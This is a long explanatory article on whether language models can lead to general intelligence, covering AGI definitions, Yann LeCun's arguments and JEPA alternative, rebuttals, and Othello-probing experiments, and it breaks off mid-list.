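# Can language models lead to general intelligence, and what follows if they do not match humans in every domain?

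## What the dispute is about

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, solve problems and handle images. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with broad and flexible competence at roughly human level, though people who use the term disagree about most parts of this definition.

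The dispute is over whether language models can lead to general intelligence. Critics hold that a system trained mainly on language will always lack some part of human understanding, most often the visual, spatial or temporal part, and so cannot become generally intelligent. Some opponents answer that the models are acquiring the missing part. Others answer that general intelligence does not require it, or that a system can take over much important work without being generally intelligent.

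The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the press to "the AGI era". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", as the Hindustan Times noted in *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Building a language model

Developers start with an enormous body of text and a program that splits it into tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word but sometimes a fragment such as "ing" or a punctuation mark. Each token has a number, which the network turns into an embedding, a list of values it can calculate with. People take in text by sight or touch, while a language model has a separate channel for it. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) describe this channel as flawed and lossy in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They cite models' trouble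 with spelling, which makes sense if a word arrives as one unit rather than as separate letters.

Pre-training, the stage that gives the model most of its knowledge, repeats one task over trillions of tokens. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Nobody programs grammar or facts into the network. To produce text, the finished model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, adds it to the end, and predicts again.

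Much of the dispute is about how much a model must learn to predict the next word. A model can memorise the answers to some sums, such as "347 + 58 =", but there are far more sums than it could store, and the method that lowers its penalty for wrong predictions across all of them is addition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a broader claim in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He says that predicting the next word is a special task because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity. Musser notes that people do not work this way, since patients who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not separate language and reasoning so cleanly.

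A freshly pre-trained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more. Developers therefore train it on examples of instructions carried out well, and then use reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the tokens of the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates the raters, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is correct. Pre-training favours the continuation a human writer would have produced, while reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including chains of reasoning that nobody wrote down. Working in steps can matter a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a sharp jump in models' ability to add large numbers when users prompted them to work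 step by step.

Language models can process images in much the same way as text. In a common design, software cuts a picture into patches, converts each patch into an embedding and places the embeddings in the same sequence as the text tokens, so that the network can predict words about a photograph much as it predicts words about a paragraph. Tool use requires even fewer additions. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries out the search, calculation or mouse click and returns the result as further input. A model that pursues a goal over many steps in this way is called an agent. The software around it, which determines what information it receives and retains and what actions it can take, is called its harness.

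Most of the leading "language models" are multimodal: they take images as well as text, and sometimes sound or video. Astra, for example, can troubleshoot problems visible on a computer screen, according to the Hindustan Times. "Trained mainly on language" no longer means "text-only", and an argument about one kind of system does not automatically apply to the other. A critic who shows that a model trained only on text cannot know what a sunset looks like needs a separate argument for a model also trained on many photographs of sunsets.

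### What people mean by AGI

The definition with the most practical weight comes from OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard splits this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each action. Neither requirement mentions vision, space or the body. A system that cannot nurse a patient or mend a roof might still qualify if it outperforms humans at enough other work to make up "most" of the total. It is unclear whether physical work counts toward that total at all. OpenAI's wording has also varied. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems "generally smarter than humans", with no reference to the economy, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission without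 defining AGI.

A more elaborate scheme comes from Google DeepMind, where Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade systems on two scales. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, either narrow or general. Performance is how well it does them compared with people:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
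- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better on some. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term. In September 2023 they rated the chatbots of the day "Emerging", but that rating is now three years old and doesn't establish how current models would rate. They treat the abilities to learn new tasks and to know when to ask for help as prerequisites, but not physical skill, which they say adds to a system's generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think two grades of generality are too few and propose five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

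Physical skill was not always optional in definitions of AGI. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term in 1997, wanted systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the researcher Melanie Mitchell attributes the change to slow progress in robotics. Once it was clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, she says, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A critic could fairly say that this made the goal easier to reach. But Morris and colleagues also allow that a system may need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. If so, a system might need a body to reach AGI even under a definition that leaves out physical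 skill.

Other definitions use different measures. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, looks at how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system's scores on ten cognitive abilities with those of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND, includes "transformative AI" in its survey of definitions. This term refers only to AI's consequences, which must amount to a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

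### Compared with whom

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. The choice of humans alone can change whether a system meets the standard. Suppose a system translates among forty languages as well as an average professional. It is far better than a typical adult, who cannot translate at all, but only average among working translators, and worse than the best translator for each pair of languages. No single person knows all forty languages, but humanity as a whole does, and translates among them better than the system.

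Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, use something close to the typical adult as their baseline. They propose testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, then finding where an AI system would rank among them on each of ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They write that a system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, but this understates how demanding the standard is. If the ten scores were independent, only about one person in a thousand (one in 2^10) would be above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the true share is higher, but it must still be well short of half, and many people whom everyone regards as generally intelligent would fail.

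Morris and colleagues set a stricter comparison, because their percentiles refer only to adults who already have the relevant skill. A system's English prose, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate writers. Sarma and colleagues describe a still stricter standard, "top human-expert dominating AI", which requires a system to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. No human has ever met that standard, since no one matches the best professionals in every field. Superintelligence is a higher standard again, which CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* defines as surpassing even the most advanced humans in every cognitive domain.

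When someone says that a model "does not match humans", they may be comparing it with an office clerk, a Nobel laureate in each science, or the whole human species. Evidence that a model performs worse than the laureates does not show that it performs worse than the clerk.

### The critics' argument

In its shortest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Language models lack ability X.
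2. General intelligence requires X.
3. Therefore language models are not a path to general intelligence.

A language model that lacks some ability X could still be a step toward general intelligence, just as a seven-year-old who doesn't know algebra could become a mathematician. The argument against language models needs the further premise that more training of the same kind will never supply X, and the disagreement is often about that premise. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and the best-known critic, defends it. He argues that language models are a dead end because predicting text will not give them a working model of the physical world.

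Critics also differ about what X is. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet and would learn much better from far less. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. These arguments are separate, and a model could pass every test of spatial reasoning without answering either.

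The premise that general intelligence requires some ability X needs its own defence, and some critics' tests for general intelligence make it harder to defend. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, proposed five tasks for an AGI: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives his pass mark as three of the five. The novel, the program and the proofs are all text, so a system that had never processed an image could pass if the test is taken literally.

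The word "path" is also ambiguous. It may mean that language models are sufficient, so that enlarging and training them further will eventually produce AGI. Or it may mean that a language model is one component of an AGI system, alongside, say, a separate long-term memory, a physics simulator or a planner. LeCun argues against the first claim. Someone could accept his whole argument and still expect the first AGI to include a language model.

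The two readings are getting harder to distinguish. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes a shift from the performance of individual models to the capabilities of systems made up of models, tools and environments. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and its parts may not be separable. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness. A critic can say that calling a calculator confirms that a model lacks arithmetic, while a defender can reply that the same argument would apply to accountants, who also use calculators.

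### What "not in all domains" implies

If critics and defenders agree that language models do not match humans in every domain, they concede very little, because this means only that the models fall short in at least one. A domain here is any kind of ability or task in which a system can be compared with people. Given a list of a hundred domains, the claim is true of a system that fails at all of them, but also of one that fails at a single domain and beats everybody at the other ninety-nine. The number of failures also depends on who draws up the list, since "spatial reasoning" can be one entry or twenty.

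Morris and colleagues try to accommodate both sides, a little uneasily. They write that a tester can show that a system has not reached a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Yet they expect the threshold for generality to be a very high percentage of tasks, but probably not all of them, because individual humans also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent. The two statements are consistent if a system may fail at rare or specialised tasks but not at ordinary ones. That leaves open how to classify a system that drafts a contract well but cannot tell which of two boxes is in front.

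People draw at least four different conclusions from the shortfall:

1. The system is not AGI.
2. It cannot become AGI.
3. It cannot do a given job.
4. It cannot have large effects.

Whether the system is AGI depends on the definition. For Burnell and colleagues, lagging behind people in even one of the ten faculties would clearly show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Under OpenAI's Charter, a system with the same lag might still qualify. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against several families of definitions, and it held only under the performance-based family. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so his results show how much the answer can vary with the definition but don't settle whether today's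 models are AGI.

The claim that a system cannot become AGI is about the future, so a poor test score today cannot establish it without a reason why the weakness must persist.

Whether a model can do a given job depends on what the job demands. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they say that researchers still have to establish such links by experiment. Weakness in a domain the job doesn't involve may do no harm, but a model that performs well on average may still not be good enough if its errors are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses "jagged" to describe a model that answers one prompt correctly and then gets a very similar one confidently wrong. A worker who cannot tell beforehand which prompts the model will get wrong has to check every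 answer. The paper cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

AI can have large effects before it reaches AGI. The Charter predicts that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI". Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may arrive before a system meets any definition of the term. The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a related argument about bureaucracy, where an AI needs to master documents and rules but does not need a body. A new capability also does not have large effects immediately. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and its effect on society, and note that American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show the full productivity gains. They doubt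 that software will take as long.

Each of the four conclusions needs its own evidence. Experiments with board games and taxi routes can show what a model learns about space from sequences alone, which bears on whether its weaknesses are permanent. A scorecard of abilities can show whether a model counts as AGI under one definition. Neither can show whether the model can process an insurance claim, so that has to be tested by giving it claims to process.

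## Yann LeCun's argument that language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun argues that further training will not bring language models to human-level intelligence. His reasons are that text contains too little data, that errors build up as a model writes, that next-token prediction doesn't work on images and video, and that language models cannot plan. Some of these objections apply only to training on text alone, but others would apply to any language model, even one trained on many images.

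LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs. He accepts that language models are useful and, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, that they are becoming really good at writing code. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he is certain that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he doesn't think larger language models will get there.

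### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares two quantities of data. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put a typical training corpus at 10^13 tokens of about two bytes each, which makes 2 × 10^13 bytes. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old, he went on, has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

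16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

By this count, the child has taken in nearly sixty times as much data as the language model before learning to read. LeCun concludes that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, and very little from language.

The ratio depends heavily on the figure of 20 megabytes a second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a set of notes that checks his figures, cites an estimate of 8.75 megabits a second for each eye, or about 2 megabytes a second for the pair. That cuts the child's total to 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. LeCun himself now uses the lower rate. In a keynote to computer-vision researchers, published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 in September 2026 as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he counted two million nerve fibres carrying one byte a second each. (The published text gives the child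 60,000 waking hours, but four years contain only about 35,000 hours. His usual 16,000 produces the total he states.) Text corpora have also grown, and he now puts a typical one at about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10^14 bytes. The estimated ratio of the child's data to the model's therefore fell from nearly sixty in 2024 to about one in 2026.

| Assumed rate, both eyes | Bytes by age four | Compared with 2 × 10^13 bytes of text | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
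|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MB/s | 1.15 × 10^15 | 58 times | 12 times |
| 2 MB/s | 1.15 × 10^14 | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.2 MB/s | 1.15 × 10^13 | 0.58 times | 0.12 times |

The bottom row is hypothetical and assumes that nine-tenths of the signal at 2 megabytes a second is repetition. The real share may be higher, since *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* suggests that the information content is probably orders of magnitude below the raw count. For example, a child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about seven gigabytes of data but learns almost nothing new.

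Fridman raised a version of this objection, saying that language is already compressed and so holds more per byte. LeCun agreed, but argued that redundancy is an advantage, because a system that learns by prediction can only learn from data in which one part helps to predict another, and video has far more of that than text. He has a point, since a ball's position in one frame predicts its position in the next because motion follows rules, and the system is supposed to learn those rules. But a blank wall is more redundant than the ball, and the system learns almost nothing from it. The amount of useful structure in the data is what matters, and counting bytes doesn't measure that for video or text.

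A better version of the argument, which leaves out the bytes, is that people rarely write down what everybody knows, so text may lack the knowledge that infants pick up by watching. LeCun says babies learn that unsupported objects fall at around nine months, long before anyone could explain it to them. Fridman replied that this knowledge gets into text indirectly. If he knocked over a cup, someone would make a joke about it, and from a trillion such jokes a reader could work out that cups fall and mugs break. LeCun doubted this. He grants that a model can learn from text that nobody travels from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but he thinks most of what babies learn is absent from text. Whether he is right is an empirical question, and experiments on models trained only on game moves or taxi routes bear on it.

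Both versions are arguments against training on text alone, so a developer could accept either and respond by adding video. Even on LeCun's account, though, a lack of sensory data can't be the whole problem. He often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of recordings and still no car that drives itself everywhere. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles. The teenager has much less driving data than the car but, LeCun thinks, has a good model of how objects behave. His case therefore has to rest on how machines learn as well as on how much data they get.

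### Errors that build up

In a seminar at New York University, LeCun showed slides declaring that "auto-regressive LLMs are doomed", as PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* reports. Autoregressive means that every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces the thread in which he set out the mathematics. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token stays inside with probability 1 − e. If the second token has the same chance, and nothing later can rescue an answer that has gone wrong, both stay inside with probability (1 − e)^2. For an answer of n tokens:

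probability of success = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate is one token in a thousand and the answer is 5,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, the chance of success is 0.999^5000, or 0.7%. Miranda (2026) expresses this as a half-life in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The chance of success halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate is 1%, and about every 700 if it is 0.1%. LeCun allows that training can reduce the error rate, but says it cannot eliminate the problem.

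Suppose the model catches and repairs 90% of its errors. The rate of lasting errors falls to one in ten thousand, and success over 5,000 tokens rises from 0.7% to 61%. If it repairs 99%, success is 95%. But success still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer, because some errors are never repaired. With 90% repaired, the success rate for an answer of 50,000 tokens is again 0.7%.

The curve levels off if the model can always recover eventually. Miranda describes a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose the model slips with probability 0.001 per token and, once off track, returns with probability 0.01 per token. As the answer gets longer, the model's chance of being on track settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%. A proof checker can make recovery more likely by rejecting invalid steps and letting the model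 try again. Miranda proposes testing which curve fits real systems better, but reports no results.

LeCun told Fridman that the independence of errors is "a very strong assumption", but the argument doesn't need it. If e is the chance that a token is wrong given that everything before it was right, then the chance that a whole answer is right is the product of 1 − e for each token, whether or not errors are independent. That product still shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer if errors are permanent and e never falls below some fixed level above zero.

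Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the fixed error rate. They argue that most tokens follow almost automatically from the surrounding text, and that lasting damage comes from errors in a few "key tokens", such as a factual claim or a logical "not". They cite a measurement that put key tokens at about 9% of tokens in natural text. Even so, a 5,000-token answer would contain 450 key tokens, and with a 1% error rate on each, its chance of success would be about 1%. The decay slows only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. If their number grew with the square root of the length, 5,000 tokens would contain about 71 of them, and the chance of success would be 49%. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this slower growth as a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model on a single benchmark.

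Their evidence from repeated sampling is stronger. In one experiment they cite, researchers had a model solve each school math problem several times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points without any retraining. This works when separate attempts make different mistakes, but it doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, because then every attempt fails in the same way.

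The claim that errors are permanent is just as contentious. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which supports LeCun, assumes that extending two sequences never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier mistake. This assumption is reasonable if success means reproducing a reference text, but much less reasonable for a worked solution in which the model flags a wrong step and finishes correctly. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) also treats early errors as a serious structural problem, but its remedy is to train models to erase faulty steps. The problem was real in older systems. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that total error in the text generators of its day grew with the square of the text's length.

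METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has measured models on much longer tasks. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at at least 16 hours, though METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

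These figures undermine the practical conclusion that long outputs are hopeless. They don't refute the formula, which gives a horizon sixty times longer if e per minute of work falls by a factor of sixty. A test of the formula would compare one model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. A model with a 16-hour horizon and a constant rate of permanent errors should complete 84% of four-hour tasks and 6% of 64-hour tasks. A model that can always recover from its errors should do much better on the long tasks. But METR cannot yet reliably measure success on the long tasks, which may also be harder for reasons unrelated to length.

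Unlike the argument about data, the error argument applies to any model that writes one token after another, even one trained on every video on the internet. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates this problem from the worry that training on next tokens may fail to teach a model to plan, since a model could have either problem without the other.

### Words and pixels

Nobody can predict the next word of a sentence exactly, but a language model can assign a probability to each token in a fixed list of perhaps 100,000.

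Images don't come from a list like that. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. LeCun argues that a model cannot represent a useful distribution over so many possibilities, and that most of the detail is unpredictable. If a camera pans across a room, a system may predict that a wall and a lamp will appear. It cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet, because nothing in the earlier frames reveals them. A system that must predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details.

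LeCun says that his group at Meta spent about ten years trying to learn good representations of images and video by reconstructing missing pixels, and he calls the result "a complete failure". His evidence is that networks trained on images with human labels recognised objects much better than the same kind of network trained to restore damaged images. He also tells Manyika that cutting video into small squares and treating each one like a word doesn't work well.

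Assigning a probability to every possible frame is intractable, but that doesn't show that a system that generates video won't learn physics. A system can produce one plausible frame without assigning those probabilities, as video generators do. According to 雷峰网, systems such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Genie rest on the bet that a system that has to make the next frame look real enough will learn the laws of physics in the process. LeCun must also show that it won't, and his evidence is mainly his group's record of failed attempts. Other researchers have chosen a middle course. PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs the video, so that people can check its predictions against what really happens, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

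The argument about pixels also does not apply to many multimodal language models. They take in images but only write text, so they never have to assign probabilities to the details of an image. In 2024 LeCun made a separate complaint about these models, calling their vision components "hacks" and saying that developers were using language as a crutch for poor visual learning. He said that feeding images to a language model may improve it but will not give it even a cat's understanding of the world. Tests of spatial and physical reasoning can check whether that is still true of current models.

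### Acting without foresight

In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), LeCun defines a "world model" as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. An agent with such a model can plan by predicting the results of different actions and carrying out those that lead to its goal. He told the audience that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without such predictions is a bad and possibly dangerous way to choose actions.

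In 2024 he explained this partly in terms of computation. A language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so the effort it spends on an answer depends on the answer's length and not on how hard the question is, whereas people stop to think about hard questions. He expected systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, but with a design "extremely different" from autoregressive models.

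Since then, developers have added considerable deliberation to the old design by training models to write out long chains of reasoning. By LeCun's own accounting, a model that writes 20,000 tokens for a hard problem and 200 for an easy one spends a hundred times as much computation on the hard one. In his 2026 keynote, he acknowledges chains of reasoning as a way to make up for the lack of thought within each token, and concedes that AI now wins mathematical olympiads. He also accepts that some systems search, by generating many candidate answers and keeping the one that a second network rates highest. But he considers this a very primitive kind of search, and thinks search should instead run over abstract representations, as he believes human thought does, before any words appear.

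He may be right that this would be more efficient. The claim that nothing else will work is harder to defend, given how far the primitive kind has gone in mathematics and programming. But a machine can often check the answer in those fields, which isn't true of most physical tasks.

The objection that agents lack foresight is also weaker for work done on a computer. When an agent deletes a file or runs a program, the result comes back as text, which language models are trained to predict. LeCun himself says that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, but that the reality need not be physical and could be a simulation. A model could predict quite well what happens when someone rejects an invoice, even if it is very bad at predicting what happens when someone pulls the bottom plate from a stack.

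### The alternative: JEPA

LeCun's proposed replacement is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which he introduced in 2022. Training works roughly like this:

1. Take a complete image or video clip and make a damaged copy, for example by masking a large block of it.
2. Run both versions through encoders, networks that turn each one into a list of numbers called its representation.
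3. Have another network, the predictor, take the damaged copy's representation and predict the complete version's representation.
4. Adjust the networks to make the prediction more accurate.

The system never has to restore the missing pixels. If the clip shows a car on a tree-lined street on a windy day, the representation can keep the car's speed and the fact that the leaves are moving, but drop the path of each leaf. LeCun compares this to using the gas law to predict pressure from temperature and volume without tracking the position of every molecule. He thinks language models can skip this step because people already leave out most of the unpredictable detail when they put things into words.

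Training can fail through what researchers call collapse: the encoders output the same numbers for every picture, so the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. One remedy is to show the system pairs of different images and push their representations apart. Newer methods don't need such pairs. For instance, they may apply training adjustments only through the branch that processes the damaged copy. V-JEPA, a version for video, masks the same region across 16 frames. LeCun said in 2024 that its representations let a simple classifier identify the action in a clip, and that early results suggested it could detect physically impossible events, such as an object vanishing.

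The researchers also give the predictor an action so that the system can plan what to do. If a car's camera shows the road and the wheel turns ten degrees to the right, the predictor estimates the representation of what the camera will show next. To plan, the system takes a sequence of possible actions, predicts the state after each one, and measures how far the final state is from the goal, such as having a bottle on the left side of the table. It keeps changing the actions to reduce that distance until it finds a good sequence, and only then moves. Engineers have used this method, called model predictive control, since the 1960s to plan rocket trajectories. They wrote the equations of motion by hand, whereas LeCun wants the machine to learn their equivalent from video.

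LeCun's own programme also has a large gap. He said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn for itself to plan at several levels of detail. Someone travelling from New York to Paris, for example, plans to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from the chair, but they don't plan each muscle movement.

The results so far are promising but modest. According to Transformer, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command without having seen them before, though this sort of planning is limited for now to fairly short, specific tasks. The result suggests that a system can control a real arm using predictions in representation space. It doesn't show that the approach will scale to clearing a dinner table and filling a dishwasher, LeCun's favourite example of what AI can't do. VL-JEPA, a vision-language model that he and colleagues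 published in December 2025, competes more directly with existing systems. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that it performs about as well at visual understanding as the best models of similar size with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a gain in efficiency but not yet a new ability.

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product or research results, according to LeMagIT. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that the company is starting with fundamental research and will not release a product within months. In June, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported new preprints from LeCun's circle that supported JEPA's training target but also showed that current models remain brittle. By September the company was still in a "research and building phase",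 according to its vice president Michael Rabbat, quoted in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun may be right about what language models lack, but his evidence that JEPA can supply it consists mostly of small demonstrations.

### Brown and Hassabis

Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against LeCun in a public debate that The Decoder reported. Brown compares next-token prediction to evolution. Evolution selects only for leaving offspring, yet it produced eyes and brains, so a simple objective pursued at enormous scale can produce complicated abilities that nobody designed. The analogy counters the objection that the models "just" predict the next word, but it doesn't show that predicting the next word will produce general intelligence. LeCun could also use the analogy to support his own view, since evolution acted on animals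 that had to survive in the physical world.

Brown next points out that the models solve olympiad problems that were not in their training data. This bears on LeCun's argument that fine-tuning can cover the questions most people ask but never the endless supply of unusual ones. Outside the training set, LeCun says, a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense, and in 2024 he described the result as essentially "a giant lookup table". A lookup table could not solve a new olympiad problem, so Brown's example refutes that description. It does not show that the models are reliable, because a model might solve new problems in mathematics and still fail on odd questions elsewhere.

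Brown also points to studies of the networks' internal workings, which suggest that the networks develop their own computational pathways for mathematics. Training on text might also produce pathways for space and physics, though the evidence about mathematics doesn't show that it does. Finally, he sees no sign that returns from more data and computing power are running out. Transformer agrees that there is little hard evidence of an approaching limit, while 雷峰网 writes that the gains from pre-training are visibly shrinking. Both could be right if developers now get more of their progress from the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training.

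Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds an intermediate position. At Davos in January 2026, he said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's, and thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. He said that current systems lacked the ability to learn from a few examples, continuous learning, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His definition of AGI requires every human cognitive capability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, so a system could be far from AGI and still do most jobs. He made these remarks before Astra and other models came out in the following months.

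Kahn presents Hassabis and LeCun as agreeing that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis's list is compatible with keeping the language model and adding to it, while LeCun wants researchers to start from something else. Even so, LeCun accepts a role for language models. When Fridman suggested that JEPA could handle the physical world while a language model on top worked out how to book the plane ticket, LeCun answered "Sure". The future system he proposes would plan its answer in an abstract space and then pass it to an autoregressive decoder, which would write it out one token at a time.

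## Othello games and taxi routes: what models learn about space from sequences alone

LeCun doubts that text contains most of what infants learn by watching the physical world. This is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody can list everything a large model was trained on, or every fact about the world that the text describes. Researchers have therefore turned to small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street map. They train a network on sequences of moves or turns without showing it the board or map, then look for signs that it has learned the layout.

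### Reading a board from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on an 8-by-8 board. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs across the board, whose colours keep changing.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four central squares start occupied). The network started with random weights, and the researchers did not give it the rules or the fact that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

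Before training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 93% of the time. That rate fell to 5.17% after training on championship games and to 0.01% after training on random ones. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a new network on the rest. It made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then examined the network's activations, the 512 numbers each layer produces as it processes a list of moves. They used a probe, a separate and much smaller program that predicts some fact about the situation from the activations, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. Always predicting "empty" would get 47% of squares wrong. At the best layer, the probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about a quarter wrong when trained on activations from a network with random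 weights.

The most important step was an intervention:

1. Give the network a partial game and record the moves it predicts.
2. Pick one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and adjust the activations until the probe reads that disc as black.
3. Repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information.
4. Compare the network's new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

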